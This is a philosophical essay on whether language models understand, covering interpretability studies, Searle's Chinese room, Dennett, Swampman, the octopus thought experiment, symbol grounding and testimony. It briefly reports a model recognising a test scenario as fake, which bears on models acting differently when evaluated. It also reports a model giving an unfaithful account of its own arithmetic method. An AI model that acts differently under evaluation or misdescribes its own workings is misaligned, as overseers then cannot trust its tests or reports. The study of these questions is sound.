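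In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total as about 92. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is how the carrying adder works and how textbooks explain addition, but it isn't what the researchers found in the network. Their tracing method relies on a simplified substitute for the model, and they estimate that the method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

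A wrong account of one's own method doesn't show a lack of understanding. Fluent speakers often give wrong accounts of the grammar they use, and people who are quick at mental arithmetic may not know how they do it. But the finding weakens one of Hills's signs of understanding, the ability to explain a fact in one's own words, because the model had learned the explanation separately from the skill.

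### When explaining, predicting and doing come apart

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such gaps more widely in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. About 94 per cent of the definitions were correct, but the models often failed to use the concepts they had just defined. One explained a rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then answered that it didn't rhyme.

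Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared how often a model's actions succeeded with how often its explanations were right on two tasks. When the model adjusted how a compiler translates programs to make them run faster, where it can observe little of what affects the speed, its actions succeeded more often than its explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When it tuned the settings of a learning program, where much more is visible, its explanations were right more often than its actions succeeded, by 30 points. Chacón Sartori proposes that crediting a system with understanding requires both coherent explanations that fit the facts and actions based on those explanations. With only two tasks, the reversal may not be general, and given the margin of error, the 61-point difference between the tasks could be as small as 33 points or as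 large as 91.

Both studies examine what models write and do. They can show that two abilities don't go together, but not which internal mechanism is responsible.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), used further training to investigate what a network had learned. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in many simulated solar systems, and it predicted the next positions very well. All these paths follow from Newton's law, on which the force between two bodies is proportional to

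*m₁m₂ / r²,*

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers then trained the network a little more, this time to output forces. The forces it gave didn't follow Newton's law. The formulas that best fitted them made no physical sense, and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

On Freeborn's account, the network could still understand where the planets will be, just as a forecaster can understand when eclipses happen without knowing about gravity. It would lack understanding of the forces, though this is not quite certain, because a network might encode something about forces that brief retraining fails to draw on. Still, the result is good evidence that accurate prediction had not led the network to a single law it could readily apply to a new question.

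These studies mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may no longer show some of the failures. Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, a model from 2020. In all three trials, it correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in another three it gave 10 each time as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They warn that larger models may stop making such errors but keep the fractured organisation behind them, as in the second skull network, which makes no visible errors. That is possible, but because the hypothesis is compatible with both right and wrong answers, it needs evidence from inside the models.

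Some newer internal evidence points towards more unity. According to Sekatskaya, Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a shared workspace, called J-space, in advanced models. Local parts of the network handle routine grammar and association, while problems with several steps pass through the workspace, whose contents affect what the model writes next. From those contents, the researchers could tell that a model had classed a test scenario as "fake" before it produced any text. Sekatskaya compares the workspace with global workspace theory and thinks the findings decisively establish processes that are functionally like human deliberation. As she reports them, the findings support the existence of a shared stage of processing that influences the answer. To call that deliberation, we would also need to know that the steps depend on one another as reasons and conclusions do.

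### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) offer a way to interpret such mixed results. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a system connects.

Conceptual understanding involves connecting different appearances of one thing. The main example comes from research on Claude 3 Sonnet, which found an internal feature that became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or showed a picture of it. The feature reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, which a correlation with the bridge would not show on its own.

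State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding connects many facts through a compact rule. Grokking is Beckmann and Queloz's clearest example, because the network stops relying on stored sums and computes them all with one mechanism.

By this standard, the addition network has principled understanding of addition modulo 113, although nothing in it connects those numbers with counting or hours. Many people will find this too generous. It is easier to accept the claim that in one respect the network resembles someone who understands. The conventionally trained skull network falls short in that respect, because no single part of it is responsible for the symmetry of the face it draws.

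Beckmann and Queloz think a language model can occupy several tiers at once. It can memorise some passages word for word, use crude shortcuts for some questions and apply a general mechanism to others. We should therefore ask which mechanism produced a particular answer. Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is similar. He thinks these systems often understand in his thin sense, but that their competence is spread over many locally reliable fragments instead of resting on a few reusable principles.

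The findings can support claims of this kind only when combined with a theory of understanding, and neither an ability theorist nor Searle has to accept the theory that Beckmann and Queloz start from. The experiments do show that the internal differences philosophers imagined exist in working machines, and that researchers can sometimes identify them.

### How far the matches extend

Only some of these networks are behaviourally equivalent in the sense that troubles a behaviourist. The early and late versions of the addition network agree on the training pairs but disagree on most others. A language model and a person who both pass an exam may still differ on the next question. In such cases a behaviourist can ask for more tests.

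Modular addition allows a complete test, since the numbers from 0 to 58 form only 3,481 pairs. The two skull networks also match at every pixel, but only on the grid that Kumar and colleagues used. Lehman and Stanley show why the range matters with the function *y* = |*x*|, which turns negative numbers positive. They built one network by hand from the formula

*|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),*

and it is correct for every number. A network trained on examples between −1 and 1 can match it there and go wrong further out.

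Whether the skull networks are behaviourally equivalent also depends on whether lessons count as inputs. If they don't, the networks have the same dispositions over the whole grid and still differ inside. If they do, the networks are not equivalent, because the same lesson leaves one with a face and the other with a mess. For a person, counting lessons as inputs seems more natural, as it did for the pupil who forgets every correction. A behaviourist can therefore accept most of what Kumar and colleagues say about why organisation matters. But if both networks have stopped training for good, it is less obvious that the tidier one understands anything more.

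### Systems trained on human text

Behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling when a system has learned it by copying. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem. We take certain behaviour as a sign of feeling in an animal because the animal is unlikely to produce it otherwise. A language model has learned from human writing, including many descriptions of pain, pleasure and reflection. It would produce the same signs whether it felt anything or not, so they are not much evidence that it does.

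Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober's mimicry argument is similar. Some harmless flies have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp. A wasp's stripes go with a sting, but we can explain the fly's stripes by their resemblance to the wasp's, so they give us no reason to expect a sting. Likewise, if engineers build a machine to sound like a conscious person, that explains why it sounds like one, and we need some other reason to think it is conscious. The argument removes one reason for thinking the machine is conscious, but doesn't show that it isn't.

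Both arguments are about consciousness and apply only partly to understanding. They apply well to a confident tone, the right vocabulary or the sentence "I see why that works". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) similarly advises against treating fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires, and recommends describing what a system can reliably do. The arguments apply less well to a correct answer to a new problem. A fly can have the stripes without the sting, but a system can't imitate solving an equation nobody has solved before without actually solving it. The mimicry argument doesn't settle how the system solved it or whether that method amounts to understanding.

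The obvious reply, like the other minds reply to Searle, is that we accept the same tests for people. Children also learn to talk by copying, and a student may learn the phrases of an explanation before understanding it, yet teachers still judge understanding by what students say and do.

Mancoridis and colleagues give a reason why an exam can work for people but fail for machines. People misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways, so a few dozen well-chosen questions can reveal their mistakes, but the same questions may not reveal mistakes that no student would make. This justifies testing machines differently, but not refusing to test them, and the same reasoning would apply to a person who had memorised the answers to every past paper.

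Internal evidence has an advantage here, because training on human text rewards a network for its outputs, not for internal organisation that looks like understanding. Nobody trained the addition network to arrange its numbers in a circle. That advantage could disappear if developers selected networks for their scores on measures of internal organisation, since a network might then acquire the features researchers look for without using them to produce its answers.

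## Whether a system's meanings are its own

The addition network places its 113 numbers around a circle, but the same circle could equally represent 113 seats at a round table. We take it to represent numbers because the researchers decided what the inputs stood for. The example of the woman who predicts eclipses raised a similar problem, since an exact copy of her model could exist in a world with a different moon. If structure doesn't determine what a system's states are about, something else must, and for a computer the obvious candidate is the people who use it.

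### Borrowed meaning

A street map is about Paris because somebody drew it to show Paris and people use it to find their way around there. If spilled ink dried in the same pattern, the stain would not be about anything unless someone took it for a map. Philosophers say that the map has derived intentionality, because what it is about depends on what people think and intend. A thought about Paris seems to need no user. If it did, it would be about Paris only because of some further thought, which would need a user in turn. So it is natural to conclude that thoughts have original intentionality, meaning they are about things in their own right.

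Searle draws this line between minds and computers. In a 1989 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that formal symbols have no meaning "except insofar as someone outside the system gives it to them". Haugeland had made the same charge in 1981 by comparing computers with books, which don't mean anything by the sentences in them. If an engineer loads an encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions, the answers are about volcanoes or Venice only because people wrote the entries and can read the replies. Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, and that we do the adding by using them. If that is right, neither the table adder nor the carrying adder does arithmetic, despite the carrying adder's better method.

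### A vending machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett denies that our minds differ from our machines in this way. He begins with an American drinks machine that enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. We can say that Q means "a quarter has arrived". Some worthless metal discs also put the machine into Q, and we call this a mistake, but only because the machine's owners wanted it to detect quarters.

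Someone then ships the machine to Panama. For many years, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as the American quarter, so the two coins had the same weight, size and metal. The machine works exactly as before. If a local drinks company chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, Dennett says that the same physical state now means "a quarter-balboa has arrived", and an American quarter triggers that state in error. If the machine reached Panama by accident, the state means nothing when the first coin triggers it there, although someone may soon find a use for the machine.

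Searle could accept all of this about a vending machine. Dennett's next example is meant to extend it to people. Suppose you want to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. To protect the capsule, you build a robot around it that can find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots. You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans, and some of them may go against your interests. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot's states are about energy or danger only because you built it to look after you. But according to Richard Dawkins, organisms are survival machines that natural selection has shaped to preserve genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's meanings are derived, so are ours.

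*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) finds four claims in Dennett's discussion: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that nothing has original intentionality. It argues that he establishes none of these claims for thoughts. They are also hard to combine, since the second presupposes the distinction that the third denies.

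Dennett says, more carefully, that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does, and he adds that natural selection represents nothing. The map got its meaning from people who already had thoughts about Paris, but our ancestors' brains got theirs from a process that had no thoughts. Dennett's argument therefore redraws the distinction, which is now between meaning that depends on somebody's earlier thoughts and meaning that arises without any. Having a designer doesn't settle which kind of meaning a machine has, because the capsule robot may develop states that its designer never thought of.

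A frog snaps at flies, and it will also snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. The signal from its eye might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", and if it means the last of these, the frog isn't mistaken about the pellet. Dennett holds that when the frog's evolutionary history supports several readings equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct, and that the same is true of human thoughts. This conclusion is harder to accept, and many philosophers reply that they know perfectly well that they are thinking of a horse and not of a horse-or-something-very-like-one. Even if Dennett is right, some readings are ruled out, since nothing in the frog's history supports the reading that its signal is about Paris.

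### Cameras, wheels and more symbols

Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, cooked or eaten one. Supporters of the robot reply to Searle grant that a computer shut in a room can't understand the Chinese word for hamburger. They suggest giving the computer a camera, wheels and arms so that it can learn as a child does.

Searle answers by adding a paper tape to his room. The tape carries a stream of digits, which the man combines with the Chinese characters by following his rulebook. The digits come from a video camera, but he does not know this. He has more work to do, but he learns no more about hamburgers from the digits than he did from the characters. Searle concludes that sensors only supply more symbols.

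This answer relies on the man's ignorance, which is no better evidence about the robot than it was about the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the robot, asked in Chinese what it sees, replies "My old friend Shakey", while Searle, asked in English, could report only the same four walls. If the robot smashed up Tokyo while Searle followed his instructions, Searle would not be guilty of it.

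Jerry Fodor, responding in 1980, was more sympathetic to Searle. He agreed that running the right program isn't enough for having beliefs, but thought that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have them. He said that a man in the robot's head isn't the right kind of connection, and that nobody yet knew what is. Causes might matter for symbols as they do for photographs. A photograph is of Turing because of how light from him reached the film, even if everyone who looks at it takes him for somebody else. Searle looks for something the man could discover by inspecting his symbols, but on a causal theory, the connection gives the symbols their meaning whether or not anyone inside the system knows about it. Dennett therefore accuses Searle of confusing meaning with awareness of meaning.

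The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters leads only to other strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad proposed connecting some basic symbols to two kinds of sensory representation. Iconic representations copy the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and categorical ones pick out the features that distinguish, say, horses from everything else. Someone who has connected "horse" and "stripes" to such representations can learn "zebra" from a description, so the dictionary becomes useful once a few of its words are grounded in the senses.

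In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object that Harnad has connected symbols only to other states of the same system, and still has to explain how those states come to be about horses. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its states for the word "dog" would have rich links to barking and to the look of dogs, but the network would have received only records of other people's dealings with dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensory data is neither necessary nor sufficient for a connection to the world.

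Harnad could fairly point out that dogs caused those recordings, much as Turing caused his photograph. But dogs also indirectly caused much of what people have written about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that text carries less information about the world than recordings do, but they regard this as a difference of degree. If they are right, a camera may give a system much better information without giving it a new kind of meaning. Harnad later held that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

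### Meaning from history

A representation must be capable of being wrong, and causes alone can't explain how it could be. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. Suppose that horses cause a certain state in someone's brain, and that on dark nights cows cause it too. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "horse, or cow on a dark night", and the person makes no mistake when a cow causes it. Many philosophers explain error by looking at how the representation came to exist.

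Ruth Millikan's theory begins with what she calls proper functions. Roughly, an item has the proper function of doing *F* if:

1. it descends, by some kind of copying, from earlier items;
2. those items did *F*;
3. their doing *F* helps to explain why there are still items of this kind.

Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have them. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, but is failing to perform it. Millikan treats signals similarly. The frog's signal means whatever had to be in front of the frog's ancestors for their snapping to benefit them. Small dark spots as such didn't benefit them, so the signal means something like "food", and it is wrong when the pellet causes it.

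Dretske appealed instead to what an individual learns during its life. Suppose a young bird eats a bitter orange butterfly and is sick. From then on, the brain state that such butterflies produce makes the bird avoid them. The state now controls what the bird does because of what it indicates, and so, on Dretske's account, it has acquired the function of indicating bitter butterflies. When a harmless lookalike produces the same state, the bird mistakes it for a bitter butterfly.

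Fodor asked when the learning is supposed to end. If a lookalike turns up in the first week, it may count as part of what the state comes to mean, and if it turns up later it counts as a mistake, but nothing marks the point where learning stops. Dretske's theory also implies that animals have no innate beliefs, which he accepted. Dennett finds this arbitrary, since natural selection can also shape what a state does, over many generations. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and the behaviour has a clear purpose although the chick has learned nothing.

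Both theories allow that a machine could have original intentionality. Dretske told Dennett that an engineer could build something that acquired it by learning, but not something that had it when first built.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. Davidson and Swampman match in behaviour, functional organisation and physical causes, and differ only in their pasts.

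Davidson concluded that Swampman doesn't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone before. Swampman doesn't mean anything by "house" either, since he never learned the word in the circumstances that would give it a meaning. Dretske's theory has the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares states like Swampman's, on this view, to counterfeit money, which may look perfect but has the wrong origin. Dretske also discussed a car that came into existence by chance. If the pointer on its dashboard doesn't move when someone fills the tank, the pointer isn't broken, because it was never supposed to show the fuel level.

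This verdict raises a serious problem. If someone shouts that the house is on fire, Swampman runs outside because of exactly the same brain events that would have made Davidson run. We would explain Davidson's running by his belief that the house was on fire, but anyone who denies that Swampman has beliefs needs a different explanation for the same movement with the same immediate causes. Swampman's heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood either, although a doctor who heard it falter would treat it like any other heart.

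Millikan has replied that she is describing what thoughts actually are, as a chemist describes water, and that a strange imaginary case no more counts against her theory than an imaginary liquid that looks like water counts against the chemist's. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of animals, but it makes the theory less useful for judging a new kind of system, because it is unclear whether such a system resembles the known cases.

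A functionalist can say that Swampman has beliefs from his first second, because his states already have the right causal roles. This explains his behaviour, but not what his beliefs are about. He has a thought that he would express with the words "my wife", but no event in his life connects it to any particular woman. If lightning had produced him on a distant planet with an identical house and an identical woman in it, his brain would be the same. The functionalist has to say either that his thought is about Davidson's wife because of something other than his past, or that it is not yet about anyone.

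Some philosophers tie meaning to consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terry Horgan holds that original intentionality requires conscious states whose felt character is itself about something. Swampman's brain would presumably produce the same experiences as Davidson's, so his thoughts would have original intentionality immediately. But it is unclear how a feeling could pick out one of two identical women, and people have many beliefs they are not conscious of at any given moment.

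Swampman's states may also acquire their meaning gradually. Within a few days he would be correcting his expectations about the actual house and street and keeping the ones that worked. This fits Dretske's account of learning well, but Fodor's difficulty about the whistle returns. Dennett would see no difficulty here, because he doesn't think there has to be a fact about when the change happens.

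The history-based verdict is more convincing for some thoughts than for others. Swampman plausibly can't think about a particular friend, but it is much less plausible that he doesn't grasp why we carry digits when we add. He could explain the method and work out how it would change if we counted in base seven, and it is hard to see how having had a childhood would add to that. Dretske could insist that Swampman's numerals don't yet stand for numbers. But then his lack of a history would take away only the subject matter of his explanation and leave everything else we would call his grasp of carrying.

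### The octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways in the other's place.

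Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate:

*M ⊆ E × I,*

where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* the set of communicative intents. A request for a coconut pairs a string of words with something the speaker wants, and what the speaker wants usually concerns things other than words. The octopus receives only the expressions. Bender and Koller hold that no quantity of them will supply the other half of the relation, and they say the same about a language model that learns only from text.

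Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example when the castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often answered such questions plausibly, so they change the story so that the castaways never notice. The failed prediction suggests that text contains more information about coconuts than Bender and Koller thought. It doesn't show whether the octopus means anything by "coconut", and that part of the argument no longer depends on the octopus's messages differing from a person's.

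In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that much of a concept's meaning consists in its role among other concepts. "Widow", for instance, gets much of its meaning from its connections with marriage and death, and "unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns. A language model could learn these connections from text.

Some evidence supports this. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few colour words with the numbers that produce those colours on a screen. The model then gave roughly the right numbers for colour words not among the examples, so the relations between the words in the model must have resembled those between the colours. Patel and Pavlick got similar results with directions on a small grid, even after rotating it.

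But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent, and something has to make one of them a description of our world. A supporter of conceptual roles might answer that a whole language has a far less regular shape than the circle in the addition network, and so might fit only one world. That could well be true, but a network can fit a world without being about it, just as the ink stain fits Paris perfectly without being about Paris.

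In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen look for the missing connection in the community that produced the text. They point out that many people who use the name of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano know almost nothing about him, and some of what they believe may be false. These people still refer to him because they picked the name up from others in a chain that leads back to him. If ants happened to trace a sentence containing his name in the sand, the name would not refer to him, because no such chain would connect the ants to him. A language model's training text comes from people in the chain, so it is more than bare form, and Mandelkern and Linzen see good reason to think that the model's words can refer.

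By the same reasoning, the octopus's "coconut" may refer to coconuts. Bender and Koller could object that the octopus doesn't intend to use the word as the castaways do, and on some versions of the theory a speaker needs that intention to join the chain. Without some such requirement, a parrot's words would refer too. But borrowed reference alone is no reason to dismiss the proposal, since most people have borrowed nearly all their names for distant or long-dead things.

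Coelho Mollo and Millière's own answer appeals to history, as Millikan and Dretske do. Training is a kind of selection, since it strengthens some of a network's internal states and weakens others according to their effects. They give special weight to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. Suppose people ask how high the Eiffel Tower is, and raters favour the correct figure. Training then strengthens the states that led to that figure, and those states are there partly because they match the tower. They have acquired the function of carrying information about its height, so a wrong figure is a misrepresentation, not just unlikely text.

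Engineers who train a system decide what counts as success and leave the internal states to develop, as a farmer does when choosing which sheepdogs to breed. Nobody would say that a dog's perception of sheep is about sheep only because of what the farmer thinks. This comparison is a reply to the objection that any function resulting from training comes from the engineers, because they chose its goal.

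A more serious problem is that raters reward what they believe or like. If most of them were wrong about the tower's height, training would strengthen the wrong figure. The states might then have the function of tracking what raters will accept, much as the frog's signal might mean "small dark moving thing". But the frog gets no food from a pellet, whereas a model gets the same reward for a falsehood its raters like as for a truth. The case that the states have the function of tracking the world is stronger when the reward depends directly on the world, as it does when a program the model writes has to run.

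Beckmann and Queloz apply these ideas to the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They concede to the sceptic that any network that compresses its data efficiently will contain states that correlate with things in the world, so they report two further conditions from recent work by Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026). The state must help cause the system's behaviour concerning the thing it correlates with, and the system must use the state in a way that explains its success. The bridge feature seems to meet both conditions. When researchers turned the feature up, the model described itself as the bridge. This counts as an error only if the feature has the function of representing the bridge, and Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument to show how training could give it that function.

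None of this was meant to prove that language models understand anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave that question aside, though they think a connection to the world is probably not enough for understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that it is then unclear what the connection achieves. It would still answer the charge that a computer's symbols mean something only to us. People also use words that refer to things they don't understand. A pupil who has just heard the word "mitochondria" from a teacher can ask what mitochondria are, and the question is about mitochondria even though the pupil understands nothing about them yet.

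## Whether understanding can be passed on by telling

When a pupil asks what mitochondria are, a teacher can reply that they release energy from food in a form that cells can use. If the pupil follows the sentence and has reason to trust the teacher, he then knows this. Many philosophers doubt that being told could also make him understand how cells get their energy.

In philosophy, testimony means telling people things that they accept on the speaker's word. Hazlett uses "pessimism" for the thesis that testimony cannot transmit understanding in the way it transmits knowledge of facts. Pessimists can still accept that explanations are useful, because the thesis only compares understanding with knowledge. Linda Zagzebski, one of its best-known defenders, accepts that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding. Hazlett limits his discussion to understanding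 why something is so and understanding a subject matter, and he sets aside mathematics, morals, art and religion because they raise further questions.

Duncan Pritchard gave the standard example in 2010. A father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The son believes him but has no idea how faulty wiring could cause a fire. Pritchard thinks being told this is not enough for the son to understand why the house burned down.

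A simpler diagnosis, in Malfatti's *On Understanding and Testimony* (2019), is that a five-year-old doesn't understand the sentence, because he has no idea what would have to happen for wiring to be faulty. If so, it is doubtful that he even knows that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the example doesn't separate knowledge from understanding.

That may be right about a small child, but suppose the hearer is instead a lodger in the house who knows that wires carry current to the lamps and that a lamp goes out when its wire is bad. She follows every word of the fire investigator's report and has good reason to trust him. But she thinks of a bad wire as one in which nothing happens, so she can't see how it could start a fire. She doesn't know that a loose connection resists the current and can become hot enough to set fire to the timber beside it. An electrician who hears the same report understands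 at once.

### From Plato to Burnyeat

In Plato's *Republic* (518), Socrates says that the power to learn is already in the soul and that education turns it in the right direction. He denies that education puts knowledge into souls that lack it, as if it could put sight into blind eyes. In the *Theaetetus* (201), he describes a jury that hears about a crime only an eyewitness could know about. Even if the jurors reach the right verdict, they have a true judgement without *episteme*. The usual translation of *episteme* is "knowledge", but most of us think we know a great deal that other people have told us. Partly for this reason, Myles Burnyeat and some other scholars of ancient philosophy prefer "understanding".

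Augustine goes further in *De Magistro* ("On the Teacher"), a dialogue with his son Adeodatus. He argues that words by themselves teach us nothing and at most prompt us to look into things ourselves, with the senses or the mind. No one, he says, would be foolish enough to send a son to school to find out what the teacher thinks. Pupils at a lecture consider within themselves whether what they hear is true. When they see that it is, they have learned it from the truth within them, which Augustine identifies with Christ.

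As a claim about all knowledge, this is hard to believe, since we can learn the date of a battle only from other people. Burnyeat relates it to understanding instead. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, quotes his argument that understanding is essentially understanding of connections. Burnyeat's example is a schoolboy who knows on good authority that a proof works but doesn't see how it fits together. Burnyeat says that seeing this is "something one can only do for oneself".

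Nobody can understand something for you, but Hazlett points out that the same is true of belief, and so, in one sense, of knowledge. Burnyeat needs the stronger claim that the hearer's grasp of the connection has to come from her own thinking rather than from the speaker.

Plato's jury doesn't illustrate this claim very well. A witness who saw a man strike his neighbour may know less than the jurors about why the man did it. The witness's advantage is acquaintance with the event, and Hazlett considers an argument based on that.

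1. Understanding is a kind of acquaintance.
2. Testimony can't transmit acquaintance.
3. So testimony can't transmit understanding.

The argument is valid, and its second premise is plausible, since being told about someone can't make it true that you have met them. But the first premise is false of the kinds of understanding at issue. Historians understand events that happened long before they were born, and the lodger could have watched the whole fire and had no idea how the wiring caused it.

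### Is understanding an achievement?

Hazlett reconstructs another argument from Pritchard's work.

1. Understanding is an intellectual achievement.
2. Nothing that we gain by testimony is an intellectual achievement.
3. So we can't gain understanding by testimony.

This argument is also valid, but both premises are doubtful. If you come home to a shredded pillow and find the dog chewing a scrap of it, you immediately understand why the pillow is in pieces. That takes no more effort than most perception. But learning from testimony can be hard work. The hearer may need difficult concepts, may have to work out what the speaker means, and has to watch for signs that the speaker is ignorant or lying.

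Pritchard's distinction between weak and strong achievements might rescue the argument. A weak achievement is any success due to ability. A strong one also requires overcoming a significant obstacle or using a significant level of ability, and he holds that understanding is always a strong achievement. In his example of easy knowledge, Jenny arrives in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. She comes to know the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by.

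In *Testifying Understanding*, Boyd (2017) replies with another of Pritchard's examples. Tiger Woods can sink a long putt with ease, and Pritchard still counts it as a strong achievement. Woods is using a remarkable skill, and he overcame the obstacles while acquiring it. By that standard, the electrician's understanding is also a strong achievement, since she draws on years of training. But she gained it from the investigator's report, so the second premise is false. If we count only the effort she makes when she hears the report, the second premise looks more plausible, but then the first is false because she understands without effort.

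### The feeling of making sense

A different argument starts from the moment when something puzzling falls into place.

1. Understanding requires a sense of understanding.
2. Testimony can't transmit feelings, including this one.
3. So testimony can't transmit understanding.

Hazlett shows that this argument is invalid. Knowing a fact requires having the concepts to think about it. Testimony can't simply transmit those concepts, but it can transmit knowledge of the fact to someone who already has them. Similarly, knowing a fact brings the ability to draw obvious conclusions from it, but we can tell people the fact without having to transmit that ability.

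The first premise is also weak. Hazlett describes a driver whose car lurches and strains, and who suddenly realises that the parking brake is on. His feeling of insight seems to result from coming to understand the problem. In easier cases, such as the shredded pillow, there may be no such feeling.

### Can telling confer an ability?

The most serious argument relies on the ability accounts of understanding.

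1. Understanding consists at least partly in certain intellectual abilities.
2. Testimony can't transmit abilities.
3. So testimony can't transmit understanding.

The first premise has to be that understanding "consists in" the abilities. If it were only that understanding requires them, the argument would be invalid for the same reason as the argument from feeling.

Hazlett rejects the first premise. He says you can explain climate change and predict the effects of a policy because you understand why the climate is changing, so the abilities are consequences of the understanding. This argument isn't decisive, because one ability can explain another. Someone can order lunch in Madrid because she can speak Spanish, and speaking Spanish is itself an ability. An ability theorist can say that understanding is likewise a general ability, which explains the narrower ones Hazlett mentions.

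The second premise has some obvious support. Alison Hills observes that hardly anyone learns to swim or ride a bike from a textbook, and says that testimony normally has to be combined with practice. Adam Carter and Pritchard imagine a guitarist, David, who tells Roger how to play a difficult riff. Roger may believe everything David says and still be unable to play the riff.

But Grimm thinks such examples are one-sided. An American who asks how to call England only needs to hear "dial 011, then 44, then the number". Hazlett's example is a tip from the chef Jacques Pépin. If you touch your thumb lightly with your index finger, the muscle below the thumb feels like rare meat. Adding the middle finger gives medium rare, the ring finger medium, and the little finger well done. Someone who hears this can test a steak correctly the first time.

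Carter and Ted Poston answer cases like these with the example of an expert fisherman who hears from a friend how to tie a new knot. They say he is applying a general skill he already had. Grimm replies that a novice cook can follow someone's instructions and produce a passable chicken tikka masala. If the novice was only applying an old skill, it must have been the skill of following directions. Making a curry and mixing a cocktail would then take the same ability, which is hard to accept.

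Grimm's description seems more natural, and it makes the second premise false as a general claim. Testimony can give people new abilities close to those they already have. Similarly, suppose the investigator tells the lodger that a loose connection resists the current and so gets hot, and that this one was touching dry timber. Since she already knows that hot metal can set fire to wood, she can now work out that the house would have survived if someone had switched off the power, and that the same fault in a heater could scorch a carpet. A short explanation has given her the kinds of ability on Hills's list.

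### What a speaker can convey

Zagzebski's further reason for pessimism is that what we understand is often a structure, which we may represent with a map, a diagram or a model, whereas a speaker gets a hearer to believe a proposition. Hazlett objects that "proposition" can mean either a sentence or anything that can be true or false. In the first sense, some ordinary knowledge isn't propositional. For example, he knows exactly where Traverse City is in Michigan. His hand is shaped like that part of the state, and he can convey the location only by pointing to a spot on it. In the second sense, a map may be propositional too.

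Besides making assertions, speakers tell stories, point to things, draw comparisons and answer questions. The investigator could sketch the loose connection for the lodger, who could interrupt to ask why the lamp kept working.

A pessimist may say that this is no longer testimony. Hazlett therefore identifies three features that distinguish testimony from other ways of learning from people. If the lodger discovers that the investigator was an impostor, she will give up her explanation of the fire. If a neighbour asks how anyone knows that the connection was loose, she can refer them to the investigator. And if the real cause was arson, she is entitled to blame the investigator for misleading her. Her understanding of the fire has all three features, so it seems to be testimonial.

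The features are much less clearly present when someone understands a proof. A student who sees why each step follows no longer depends on the teacher's credibility, and would still understand the proof if the teacher turned out to be a fraud. Burnyeat's schoolboy is learning a proof, and mathematics is one of the subjects Hazlett sets aside, so both writers may be right about their own examples.

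### Hearers who are ready

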